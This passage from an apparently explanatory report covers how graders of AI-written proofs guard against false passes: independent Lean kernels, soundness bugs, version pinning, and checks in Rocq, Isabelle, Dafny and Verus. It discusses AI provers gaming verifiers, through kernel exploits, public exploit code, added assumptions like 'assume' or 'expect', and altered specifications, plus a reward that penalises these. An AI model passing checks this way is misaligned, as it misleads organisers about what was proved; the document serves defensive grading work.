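Carneiro derived lean4lean directly from the official kernel's C++ code. According to the project's own description, reproduced in Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, the two kernels probably share bugs, and lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". The two did share the Collatz bug, which lean4lean inherited.

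Shared code doesn't explain every shared bug, though. Bug #14807, in which the kernel treated stuck types as data, affected both the official kernel and nanoda. Judging by Lean's notes on version 4.33.1, lean4lean would probably have rejected the false proof. A grader that ran only the official kernel and nanoda, as many Comparator users did, would have accepted it.

No published account explains why nanoda had the same bug. One possible reason is that kernel authors have no complete specification to work from. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a chat thread about a test site for kernels, Breitner (2026) wrote that there was not much to rely on beyond the official kernel, and wondered whether the specification was simply whatever that kernel does, including its odd behaviour in corner cases. An author who settles doubtful points by matching the official kernel's behaviour will sometimes reproduce a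 mistake, even without copying any code.

Nanoda's author also wrote *What is the kernel?*, part of the guide to building kernels. A misunderstanding in the guide could therefore spread to kernels that share no code with nanoda.

Kernels can also fail together because they share a runtime. The reference-count overflow in #14838 did not affect nanoda, because it does not use Lean's runtime. lean4lean and con-leche both do, so they may have been exposed to the bug. According to the same notes, kernels that don't depend on GMP will catch the false results that old versions of GMP can produce. For faults like these, the language a kernel is written in matters more than its design.

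### Paulson's spare car

Paulson questioned whether a second kernel is worthwhile, writing that he knew of no independent checker that had caught an error a kernel had missed. Rechecking a proof requires storing all of it, which can take a lot of memory. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either.

Paulson blames stored proofs for the overloaded kernels that lead to soundness bugs. In Isabelle and its relatives, which don't need stored proofs, developers construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. Paulson calls this work "honest toil", borrowing Bertrand Russell's phrase. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and says that Isabelle, his own system, has had more bugs than either.

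The argument for small kernels is strong, but its link to stored proofs is weaker. Paulson isn't sure why type theories like Lean's don't build features such as inductive types from something more basic, and guesses that the reason is technical. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models suggests that they could. It can construct any kind of Lean inductive type from five basic ones and prove the rules for computing with it. A system could therefore keep inductive types out of its kernel and still store proofs.

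De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search, which answers part of the objection. According to Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, one of those mistakes, #14613, affected Comparator users who didn't also run an external checker.

Paulson's observation may still be true as he worded it. The developers say AI searches found the bugs, and none of them describes finding one because nanoda rejected a proof that the official kernel had accepted. But a second kernel helps a grader if it rejects the false proof, however the bug was first found, and nanoda would have done so for several of the year's bugs.

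Stored proofs also let a grader run the check separately from the submitter's code, which De Moura counts among the main advantages of proof terms. A grader of untrusted submissions depends on this isolation, while a mathematician checking an honest proof gains little from it and still needs the memory to store the proof.

### What con-leche's proof establishes

Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker, one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro was already working towards this with lean4lean, but his theory was unfinished when the bugs appeared in July. On July 30, Breitner instead asked Claude to build a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

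Con-leche avoids that overhead because its proof covers the checking program, not each run of it. De Moura calls it the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent, meaning everything it accepts has a model in set theory.

A model interprets each type as a set and each value of that type as a member of the set. `Nat` becomes the set of natural numbers, and 3 becomes one of its members. A true proposition becomes a set with a member, which stands for its proofs. `False` becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have to contain a member, which is impossible.

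The consistency proof also addresses doubts about Lean's logic, which adding more ordinary kernels could not settle. Con-leche's model shows that the rules Con-leche applies are consistent if the set theory behind the model is consistent.

This set theory is probably stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because the proof follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's type theory. According to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, that work assumed ZFC plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The model needs them because Lean has an endless series of universes, each containing the ones below it. Few mathematicians expect this assumption to lead to a contradiction, but nobody can prove it consistent without assuming something at least as strong.

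Checking con-leche's consistency proof with other kernels reduces reliance on the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's test results page, *Checker "nanoda"*, shows that nanoda accepts the exported con-leche library in 84.5 seconds. The export probably includes the consistency proof. If it does, a bug in the official kernel alone could not have let a faulty proof through.

Because the proof does not cover Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's checking algorithm, which roughly means that con-ron doesn't accept anything the algorithm would reject. De Moura thinks Rust's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so checking a proof with both kernels gives strong protection against such bugs.

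The pair gives much less protection if the consistency proof is wrong, since both kernels use the same algorithm. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a kernel will accept every valid Lean proof, since Con-leche could reject everything and still be consistent.

De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months of October. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published it. The verification would be useful even with con-leche available. Because lean4lean follows the official kernel so closely, attempting the proof should expose mistakes that the two kernels share.

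### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to compare kernels on a common set of tests. Each test is an exported text file, so the kernels don't need to handle source code, .olean files or sandboxes. The Arena had five kernels in February and 36 by December.

The tests range from single definitions to whole libraries, including Mathlib. One series of 141 small tests introduces the features of Lean's logic in sequence, so that someone writing a new kernel can add them one at a time. Nanoda's results were as follows:

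| Kind of test | Number | Nanoda's result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad declaration or proof that a kernel should reject | 97 | Rejected all |
| Valid file that a kernel should accept | 150 | Accepted 148 and gave no verdict on 2 |
| File with no agreed answer | 30 | Accepted 10, rejected 18 and timed out on 2 |

The perfect score on bad proofs is slightly less impressive than it looks. The site's connection to nanoda can't distinguish rejections from other failures and reports them all as rejections, so a crash on a bad proof would count as a correct answer. The tests also include previously reported exploits, including the one for the Collatz bug, and maintainers fix their kernels when a test fails. A high score is therefore good evidence that a kernel is free of known bugs, but weak evidence about new ones.

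The Arena has nonetheless improved the kernels. By February, Breitner had reported that writing the tests uncovered problems in both nanoda and lean4lean. In one early disagreement, nanoda accepted a declaration labelled as a theorem whose type was not a proposition, while the official kernel and lean4lean did not. James Hanson asked whether this mattered for soundness. Breitner replied that nobody could use it to prove `False`, but that kernels should probably agree on such points. Bailey added the missing check.

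This was a sensible change, but it moved nanoda closer to the official kernel. If developers resolve every disagreement this way, kernels will lose some of the variety that makes them useful as checks on each other. The category with no agreed answer helps because it lets a kernel differ from the official one without counting as wrong.

The number of kernels on the site also overstates how many independent checks are available. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust kernel that was written from scratch, not adapted from a copy of nanoda's code ("not a nanoda fork"). Kiota also recomputes some facts that the export file supplies. It rejected 95 of the 97 bad proofs and gave no verdict on the other two.

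AI models may become another source of errors shared between kernels, since two kernels written by the same model might contain the same misunderstanding. Claude Code wrote all of the kernel described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, and Claude also wrote con-leche. Con-leche has a machine-checked proof to guard against this. Vow-lean-kernel is only described as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", and it gave the wrong verdict on two of the bad proofs.

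### What `lake check --paranoid` adds

The command `lake check --paranoid` runs six programs: the official kernel, a variant of it with a hardened memory allocator, and all four additional kernels. For mistakes in the rules of checking, these are closer to three independent checks than six. The hardened variant differs from the official kernel only in how it handles memory, and lean4lean has much of the official kernel's design, so these three count roughly as one check. Con-leche and con-ron share an algorithm, so they count roughly as a second, and nanoda is the third.

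The grouping is different for mistakes in compilers and memory management. Con-ron and nanoda are written in Rust, while the others use Lean's runtime, so a bug in that runtime could affect both con-leche and the official kernel.

Based on these groups, a reasonable minimum for an AI benchmark is the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and con-ron. The organiser can run them through Comparator, which, unlike `lake check`, compares the theorem with a challenge file. Adding con-leche adds little overhead. lean4lean is worth running for important results because, as #14807 showed, even a closely related kernel can avoid a bug that two others share.

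Requiring more kernels also creates more ways for a valid proof to fail. A kernel may decline a proof because it doesn't support some feature, which is different from finding an error. The organiser should decide in advance which kernels are required, and try a newer version of any kernel that declines a proof. If one kernel rejects a proof that the others accept, someone should investigate before the score counts. De Moura asks users to report such disagreements to Lean's developers, since at least one kernel is likely to have a fault.

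### The cost of the largest proofs

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. As he recounts on Xena, he tried to compile the code in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and he compiled the proof there.

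A kernel doesn't have to repeat the tactics' searches, and the newer kernels are fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Nanoda takes 16 minutes on four threads in the Arena, but the two times may have been measured on different computers.

The Riemann proof tested several kernels on something much larger. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the evening of the release:

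| Kernel | Result |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted the export in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest source code | Accepted the export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as included with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined because they did not support one inductive type in the proof |
| lean4lean, built with the proof's version of Lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
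| lean4lean, as included with Lean 4.36.0 | Could not read the older core library that the proof used |
| Official kernel, on the export | Still running, on a single thread |

If every thread was busy throughout, nanoda used about 37 hours of processor time and con-leche about three and a half. The official kernel had already accepted the compiled files one by one, through leanchecker. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that the official kernel and con-ron both accepted the export. They also reported that dozens of people had compiled the library and produced the same export file, so a reader with a smaller computer could start from that file instead of building the project.

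Even so, Sutherland estimates that that reader would need about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space to run Comparator on the prepared files, and that con-leche alone takes about 50 GB of memory. The exported proof is a 61.6 GB text file.

Exports are so large because the format gives every part of every expression its own entry, and the entries refer to each other by number. Hanson found that the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a basic fact about addition with a one-line proof, was 572 lines long, including the definitions it relies on. The Riemann export averages about 3.6 KB per line of source code. At that rate, the repository of over 50 million lines that de Moura mentions would produce about 180 GB of text, and the billion-line libraries that some Lean users now propose would produce about 3.6 TB each.

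Compression reduced the Riemann file to 7.7 GB, an eighth of its original size, which suggests that the binary format de Moura wants could save a lot of space. But external checkers would still have to recheck everything after a small change. For a library that grows every day, they would also need to record which declarations they have already accepted and check only new ones and those affected by a change.

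Sutherland's lean4lean run checked the compiled files separately, so it needed no giant export. But it had to open .olean files, which can be dangerous when the author is untrusted. A grader for hostile submissions would also need to split the work into small pieces, but in a format that is safe to read.

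## Pinned versions of Lean and Mathlib

When Sutherland tested lean4lean on the Riemann proof, a copy built with the proof's own version of Lean accepted the proof, but the copy included with Lean 4.36.0 couldn't read its older core library. A verdict therefore depends on software versions as well as on the proof. Benchmark organisers deal with this by pinning, which means recording and keeping to the exact version of everything the grader uses.

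Pinned versions go out of date quickly. Lean 4 had its first stable release in September 2023, and a new stable release now comes out about once a month.

### What a pin fixes

A complete pin covers four things. The examples come from the stable configuration of LeanEval:

| Item | LeanEval's pin | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|
| Lean release | 4.36.0 | Tactics, default settings and the kernel |
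| Mathlib commit | fc4f59e5 | Lemmas and definitions |
| Other dependencies | An exact commit for each, including the dependencies of dependencies | Any library that the problems or proofs use |
| Benchmark commit | Saved with each result | The problems themselves |

Lake, Lean's build tool, records the versions of a project's dependencies in a file called the manifest. According to The Lean Language Reference, if the manifest is missing, Lake fetches the latest versions that match the project's settings. Two people who download the same benchmark a month apart could then build it with different versions of its libraries.

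Each Mathlib commit is expected to work with only one version of Lean, so an organiser has to update the two together. Taking a newer Lean for its bug fixes, for example, also means updating Mathlib.

The benchmark commit is easy to forget. In January 2026, Rongge announced a set of 100 category theory problems in *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*. Less than two hours later, Joël Riou pointed out that problem 76 asked for a bijection instead of an equivalence of categories, and Rongge promised to correct it. A correction like this doesn't change the Lean or Mathlib version, so only the benchmark commit shows which version of problem 76 a prover was given.

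### How an upgrade changes a score

An upgrade can break correct proofs. Lean 4.29 changed a default setting so that Lean unfolds fewer definitions when it works out implicit arguments, and some older proofs relied on the unfolding. Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026) describes an automatic repair that restores the old setting for a theorem if Lean then gets further through the proof. Lean 4.34.0 renamed many basic lemmas, including the widely used `if_pos` and `if_neg`. The old names still work but produce warnings, according to The Lean Language Reference. An AI prover that learned the old names will keep using them, so its score could fall when Lean removes them, even though it is no worse at mathematics.

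A growing library can make problems easier. Jason Rute noticed that LeanCat's first problem was already a theorem in Mathlib, so a prover only had to find it. The same can happen to any problem if someone later adds its theorem, or the main step of its proof, to the library.

LeanEval has an unusually large difference of this kind between two of its configurations. Solvers who use Lean 4.35.0 may import the library that contains the classification of finite simple groups, but those who use 4.36.0 can't because the library doesn't support that version yet. A hard theorem about finite groups might therefore have a short proof only with Lean 4.35.0.

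Definitions also change. One ProofNet exercise is about closed sets in a separable metric space. The prover has to show that any such set can be formed by combining a perfect set with a set that is finite or countably infinite. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that ProofNet therefore described one as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later version, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's newer definition, `Perfect`, so a prover can cite Mathlib's theorems about it directly. With the old wording, the prover would first have to prove that the two definitions agree.

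Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that mathematicians would treat the two definitions as interchangeable. That claim depends on what "cluster point" means. In informal mathematics, it usually means a point with other points of the set arbitrarily close to it, which excludes isolated points. Mathlib's `ClusterPt` doesn't exclude them when applied to a set in the obvious way. If the original exercise used `ClusterPt` this way, every closed set would count as perfect, and the exercise would be trivial because the whole set could be the perfect part and the empty set the countable part.

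Maintainers who replace a definition should prove in Lean that the old and new versions are equivalent. If the proof fails, the problem has changed. Compiling the new statement isn't enough. LeanEval automatically compiles each problem in every configuration the problem supports, but doesn't compare what the statements mean in different library versions. Comparator wouldn't detect a change either, because it builds the challenge and the solution with the same library.

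### The competing versions of miniF2F

People who upgrade or correct a benchmark separately create forks, which are copies that develop independently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F:

- the original release from OpenAI;
- the version from the paper *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*;
- a Lean 4 port that Kaiyu Yang maintains;
- the version used for Kimina-Prover;
- Harmonic's version.

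These forks divide the problems inconsistently and contain undocumented corrections, and papers often don't specify which fork they used. For example, the 1983 olympiad problem requires proving more in Harmonic's version, so solving it there is a stronger result.

Small differences between forks of a benchmark can reorder a leaderboard. The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems. If two forks differ in 12 of them, the same prover's score could differ by almost five percentage points. This is more than the gap between many pairs of strong provers, so a miniF2F score is ambiguous unless it is reported with the fork and commit.

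### Old pins keep old bugs

Pinning makes a result reproducible, but it also preserves every bug in the pinned release. The risk grows after a bug is fixed, because the fix and the discussion around it show where the bug was. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), a security record for the leftover-variable bug in Lean's kernel, notes that exploit code is public, although nobody has reported a real attack. A prover that can search the web might find such code, and a newer model might have seen it in training.

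An organiser should also check the original release notes, because the record lists 4.32.2 as the version that fixed the bug, whereas The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the fix as part of the earlier release.

LeanCat illustrates the conflict. It came out in January 2026 for Lean 4.19.0, and Eric Wieser found it strange to start with a version that was already seven months old. Rongge explained that the pin kept the first results reproducible and that the evaluation code depended on a search tool tied to that version. Rongge wanted to support a newer release but couldn't promise a date.

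LeanCat counts a problem as solved if everything in its file compiles. With Lean 4.19.0, a grader that uses this rule has several weaknesses:

- **The `apply?` bug.** The official fix came only in 4.20.0. The trick would probably fail here anyway, but only if the grader treats `sorry` warnings as failures.
- **The axiom list.** Adding `#print axioms` would help, but this version has the false report that Zhu found, so the grader would also have to check for errors.
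- **The kernel.** None of the 2026 fixes are in 4.19.0. Comparator alone wouldn't stop the Collatz bug, as Lean's notes on its fix warn.
- **The tools.** This version comes without `leanchecker` or `lake comparator`, so the organiser has to find or build compatible copies.

There is no sign that anyone cheated on LeanCat. But the best model in LeanCat's first results solved only 12 of the 100 problems, with four attempts at each, so even one false pass would have been a noticeable part of the model's score.

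Other benchmarks vary widely in how current their pins are:

| Benchmark | Lean version | Date of this information | Has the summer 2026 kernel fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanCat | 4.19.0 | January 2026 | No |
| Formal Conjectures | 4.22.0 | December 2025 | No |
| putnam_like | 4.27.0 | August 2026 | No |
| LeanEval | 4.35.0, 4.36.0 and 4.37.0-rc1 | Late 2026 | Yes |

LeanCat and Formal Conjectures (a collection of open problems stated in Lean) may have moved to newer versions since those dates. The old pin in putnam_like is harder to excuse, because Reservoir's *putnam_like* (2026) shows that this set of Putnam-style problems came out on August 20, more than three weeks after the fix for the Collatz bug, and still used a version without the fix. An old pin doesn't necessarily make the scores wrong, since the organiser may check proofs with a newer kernel, but a report should say if that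 was done.

### The grader's own code ages too

A grader is written for particular versions of Lean, and some upgrades change what its checks detect. For example, Axiom's instructions for permitting native evaluation in AXLE give three fixed axiom names for Lean 4.28.0 and earlier, but a pattern based on the theorem's name for 4.29.0 and later. A grader that rejects native proofs by looking for the old names would stop rejecting them after an upgrade to 4.29.0. One that permits only the three standard axioms would need no change, because it rejects all others.

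In Lean 4.34.0, the developers moved `Lean.Environment.replay` to `Lean.Kernel.Environment.replay`, which returns a different kind of environment. The old name remains for now, with a warning. This affects SafeVerify, which calls the function, according to Reservoir. This kind of change is inconvenient but fairly safe, because incompatible code usually fails to compile. The change in axiom names is more dangerous because the old check still runs but gives the wrong answer.

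Upgrades can also make a grader reject valid proofs. Until July 2026, AXLE's `verify_proof` could misclassify theorems imported through Lean's newer module system as forbidden axioms.

A hosted grader can change even when the Lean version stays the same. In April 2026, Axiom Math enabled auto-implicit for all AXLE users. This setting can turn a mistyped name into a hidden variable. In June, `verify_proof` began accepting partial definitions, so a file that failed in May could pass a month later. The June update also added the exact version of the checking software to every response, so users can tell which version produced each result.

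Organisers can catch most of these problems with a small collection of files whose correct verdicts they already know. The bad files should include an unfinished helper theorem, an added axiom, a native proof, a changed definition, a missing theorem and a declaration that bypassed the kernel. The good files should include ordinary proofs, a proof split over several files and one that imports a module. Organisers run the collection before and after each upgrade and investigate any verdict that changes. LeanEval runs its sandbox and scoring tests in its four main configurations.

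Supporting old versions takes continuing work. SafeVerify has separate versions for older releases of Lean, and LeanInteract's developers backported the Python interface's features and fixes by hand to 41 versions of Lean.

### Backporting the fixes

The least disruptive repair would be to backport the security fixes, which means adding them to the pinned version and changing nothing else. Lean's developers have done little backporting. *Kernel error in Aesop* (Goldstein, June 2025) described a project on Lean 4.20.0 in which almost every file with several definitions crashed. A release candidate for 4.21.0 solved the problem, and Goldstein asked whether fixes ever went into existing stable versions. Kevin Buzzard answered that nothing was backported at the time, and Kim Morrison said the developers weren't ready to do it for anything short of a show-stopper.

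The kernel bugs of 2026 were serious enough that Lean's developers released 4.32.1, 4.32.2 and 4.33.1 mainly to fix them, but each of these updated a version that was only weeks old. In the notes on 4.33.1, the developers recommend that everyone on 4.33.0 or earlier upgrade to it, but a benchmark that has to stay on 4.19.0 can't do so.

An organiser could copy the kernel fixes into an old version of Lean without waiting for the developers to do it. This requires someone who understands the kernel, and other people then have to trust or review the resulting private version.

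The surrounding tools also need updates. Reservoir (2026) lists an exporter for Lean 4.32.2 dated August 11, two weeks after that version came out, and none for 4.33.1. Organisers who wanted the patched versions sooner would have had to build a matching exporter themselves.

### Moving the benchmark

The organiser can instead move everything to a current release. LeanEval does this continuously, supporting the two latest stable releases and, when there is a newer one, a release candidate. If an upgrade breaks a problem, maintainers have to repair it and can't declare it incompatible with the new version. Because the supported versions are only a few weeks or months old, known bugs don't have long to accumulate.

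Formal Conjectures upgrades Lean more slowly but keeps copies for older versions. *Bumping lean versions* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a trial upgrade from 4.22.0 to 4.25.2 needed only a few changes. Moritz Firsching replied that the maintainers welcomed upgrades but preferred to upgrade one version at a time, and that they had labelled a copy for each version since 4.17. A researcher can therefore choose the copy that matches an older prover.

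Upgrading Lean or Mathlib makes old leaderboard entries hard to compare with new ones. Recompiling a saved proof takes little compute, and if the proof still compiles, the result carries over. If it fails, the cause may only be a renamed lemma, so the organiser should repair the proof or keep the old result listed under the old version. But recompiling or repairing a proof doesn't show how the prover would perform on the new version, where useful new lemmas might be available and unfamiliar names might cause errors. A fair comparison with new entrants requires running the prover again, which can be expensive and is impossible if its developer has withdrawn the model.

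### Building with the old version and checking with a new kernel

An organiser can also compile the submission against the pinned Lean and Mathlib, export the result as text with a matching exporter, and check the text with newer kernels. *Export format*, part of the guide to writing kernels, describes an export as "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem", because the checking can use separate software.

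For LeanCat, this would deal with most of the weaknesses above. Comparator would detect a missing theorem, trace the axioms itself and run kernels that contain the 2026 fixes. The problems and the library would stay the same, so new scores would be comparable with old ones that pass the same check.

Compatibility limits how old the pinned version can be. The exporter has to match the pinned Lean, as Reservoir notes, because compiled .olean files don't work across versions. The exported text is more portable. Nanoda accepted the exported Riemann proof even though it used an older core library than the one in Lean 4.36.0.

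A gap as large as LeanCat's would take more work. Current exporters write a JSON format adopted only after early December 2025, so the organiser would probably have to adapt a current exporter to Lean 4.19.0 or convert the older format. If the core library definitions behind the kernels' arithmetic shortcuts have changed since the pinned release, a current kernel might also reject valid proofs or apply a shortcut that doesn't match the older definitions. Before relying on this method, an organiser should export the old Mathlib and some proofs known to be valid or invalid, and check that the current kernels accept the valid ones and reject the others.

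This is still the best of the three approaches for a benchmark with many published results, where it works, because it updates the security without changing the test. A new leaderboard has fewer past results to keep comparable, so it can follow LeanEval's example.

### What to record with a score

LeanEval's receipts record the Lean version and the exact benchmark commit, and the saved source includes the dependency pins, so the maintainers can recreate the conditions of an old result. A published score should come with at least this information:

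- the benchmark's name, fork and commit, and the number of problems scored;
- the Lean release, the Mathlib commit and the manifest for everything else;
- the library version the prover searched, if it differs from the one in the grader;
- the grader's name, commit and settings, including the permitted axioms and the time and memory limits;
- the exporter's version, and the name and version of each kernel that accepted the proofs;
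- any private patches to these programs;
- the date of the check.

The kernel versions need their own entry because they may be newer than the Lean release that built the proofs. A grader listed only as "Lean 4.19.0" could have all of that version's bugs, or it could recheck every proof with a current kernel.

The organiser should also keep the submitted source files and, if there is enough storage, the exports. When someone finds another soundness bug, the organiser can run the repaired kernels on the saved exports and correct the leaderboard without rebuilding anything.

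## The same checks in other proof assistants and for verified programs

Rocq and Isabelle are older proof assistants than Lean. Their graders have to look for the same faults, but some of Lean's tools have no counterpart there:

| Purpose | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder for a missing proof | `sorry` | `Admitted` | `sorry` |
| List of what a theorem assumes | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles`, for oracles only |
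| Recheck in a separate program | `leanchecker` | `rocqchk` | No standard tool |
| Comparison with the organiser's statement | Comparator | No standard tool | No standard tool |

### Rocq

Rocq works much like Lean. Tactics build a proof term, and `Qed` sends the finished term to the kernel. According to the manual of Coq (Rocq's former name), `Admitted` gives up the proof and declares the goal as an axiom. This axiom has the theorem's name, so a grader can't search for one fixed name like Lean's `sorryAx` and needs an allowlist of axioms.

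In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, or prints "Closed under the global context" if there are none. It also reports disabled checks, according to the Rocq Prover manual. A Rocq file can turn off checks such as the one that recursive functions terminate, or the universe check, which prevents contradictions like Girard's paradox. A grader should reject any theorem that depends on a disabled check. It should also choose the build options itself, since one of them, `-type-in-type`, makes the logic inconsistent.

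The Rocq manual doesn't list `native_compute`, Rocq's form of native evaluation, among the things `Print Assumptions` reports, so a clean result doesn't show that the proof avoided compiled code.

Rocq's separate checker, `rocqchk`, reads .vo files, the counterpart to Lean's .olean files. By default it also rechecks imported libraries, whereas `leanchecker` does this only with `--fresh`. Neither tool runs the submitter's custom tactics. With `-o`, `rocqchk` also lists every assumption in the files it loaded, including any that the theorem doesn't use.

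Two shortcuts are unsuitable for a final check. Building with `-vos` skips most proofs. The checker's `-admit` option skips libraries that an earlier run has checked, but the Rocq Prover manual warns that an attacker might replace a library between the two runs.

`rocqchk` ignores notation and, like `leanchecker`, doesn't compare the theorem with the organiser's statement. Restating the theorem and citing the submission as its proof works here as it does in Lean, with two short files. The first, `Challenge.v`, states the task:

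```
Definition target : Prop := forall a b : nat, a + b = b + a.
```

The second, `Check.v`, cites the submitted theorem as a proof of it:

```
Require Challenge Submission.

Theorem checked : Challenge.target.
Proof. exact Submission.add_swap. Qed.

Print Assumptions checked.
```

The kernel accepts `checked` only if the two statements are definitionally equal. The organiser compiles `Challenge.v` before the submission arrives, so the submission's notation can't change the target. Compiling `Check.v` still requires a sandbox, because loading a submission may load its plugins. The organiser can then run `rocqchk` on the result in a clean process. `rocqchk` wouldn't catch a soundness bug that it shares with Rocq's main kernel. Stérin's AI search found seven bugs in that kernel.

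### Isabelle

An ordinary batch build in Isabelle rejects `sorry`. The Isabelle reference manual explains that the command works only in interactive use or when the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. The organiser should control this option and still check the result.

When `sorry` does work, it creates the theorem through an oracle, which is code whose results Isabelle accepts as theorems without proof. Makarius's *Pure/skip_proof.ML*, an Isabelle source file, names this oracle `skip_proof`. The command `thm_oracles` finds it even if the gap is in a lemma the theorem uses only indirectly, because the command follows all the theorem's dependencies.

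Isabelle also uses oracles to take results from external programs, much as Lean does with native evaluation. The manual compares declaring an oracle to adding infinitely many axioms. It warns that errors often come from the link between Isabelle and the external program, such as a faulty translation between their logics. A strict grader would therefore permit no oracles, or only a few that the organiser has reviewed.

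The manual describes `thm_oracles` as listing only oracles, so ordinary added axioms need a separate check. The simplest rule is to reject submissions that use `axiomatization`, the command for declaring axioms, but a text search for this command has the same weaknesses as text searches in Lean.

Showing that nobody tampered with the check is harder. Isabelle normally doesn't store complete proofs, as Paulson explained, so there is usually no full proof to export to a second kernel, and the grader has to rebuild the submission from source. Isabelle files can contain program code and start other programs, so the build needs a sandbox. The submitted code also runs in the same process that reports the result. Isabelle's protected theorem type prevents ordinary code from forging a theorem, but it wasn't designed to stop a hostile submission from altering the printed output.

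### Verification by an automated solver

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Here is a small Dafny program:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which have to be true whenever the method returns. A `requires` line would state a precondition, which callers must satisfy. Together they form the specification.

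*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such verifiers work. The verifier turns the program and its specification into logical conditions, called proof obligations, and sends them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. For the first branch of `Max`, the solver in effect searches for numbers with a ≥ b and m = a that break a postcondition. If it establishes that no such numbers exist, the obligation holds. Longer programs also need hints from the programmer, such as loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

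The solver usually returns only an answer, without a proof that another program could check. The trusted base therefore includes the whole solver, often Z3, and the code that generates the obligations. Both are much larger than a typical kernel. Running a second solver might reveal a bug in Z3, but not an error in how Dafny generated the obligations, because both solvers would receive the same ones.

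### Assumptions inside a program

Dafny and Verus both let authors assume facts, which is useful in unfinished work or when a program calls code from elsewhere. In a submission, these features have the same effect as `sorry` or an added axiom. A grader should forbid at least the following:

| Effect | Dafny | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts a fact without proof | `assume`, `expect` | `assume`, `admit` |
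| The verifier trusts a specification without checking the code or proof behind it | `{:axiom}`, `{:extern}` | `external_body`, `assume_specification` |
| The verifier skips part of the program | `{:verify false}` | `external` |

Dafny's `expect` checks a condition when the program runs, but the verifier assumes the condition without proving it. This is easy to overlook because `expect` looks like a test.

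The organiser's own file may legitimately contain some of these features, so a grader should look for ones the submitter added. Ma and colleagues audit every submission for such additions during training. A second check extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. A failure on either check overrides a pass from the verifier.

Their reward also makes cheating worse than an incomplete answer. It starts with the weighted share of obligations that the program satisfies, from 0 to 1. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, a changed specification costs 1, and a forbidden assumption costs 3. Either offence also forfeits the bonus. The possible scores are:

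| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumed what it should have proved | −2 or lower |

The obligations come from the original task, and the system counts them before the model starts. Otherwise a model could add a trivially true loop invariant and earn credit for proving it.

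With this reward, the main model went from solving 66.1% of unseen DafnyBench programming tasks to solving 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. The difference probably comes more from the partial credit than from the penalties, but the result shows that a strict audit is compatible with effective training.

### Specifications that require too little

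Without its second postcondition, `Max` could return a² + b², which is at least as large as both inputs. Dafny would correctly accept this program because it satisfies the specification.

Some programs have no postcondition at all. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 with ten attempts at each of the 164 simple Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification file.

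The model wasn't cheating, because the example in its prompt also had no postcondition, only a list of `expect` statements. Dafny had proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that their answers were right. A headline of "99.1% verified" would badly mislead readers who took it to mean that the answers were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues propose a check that at least one postcondition mentions the specification file. The check takes under 10 milliseconds, but it can reject a good postcondition that the author wrote out in full and accept a named condition that is always true. If the organiser supplies the specification, the exact comparison that Ma and colleagues use is better.

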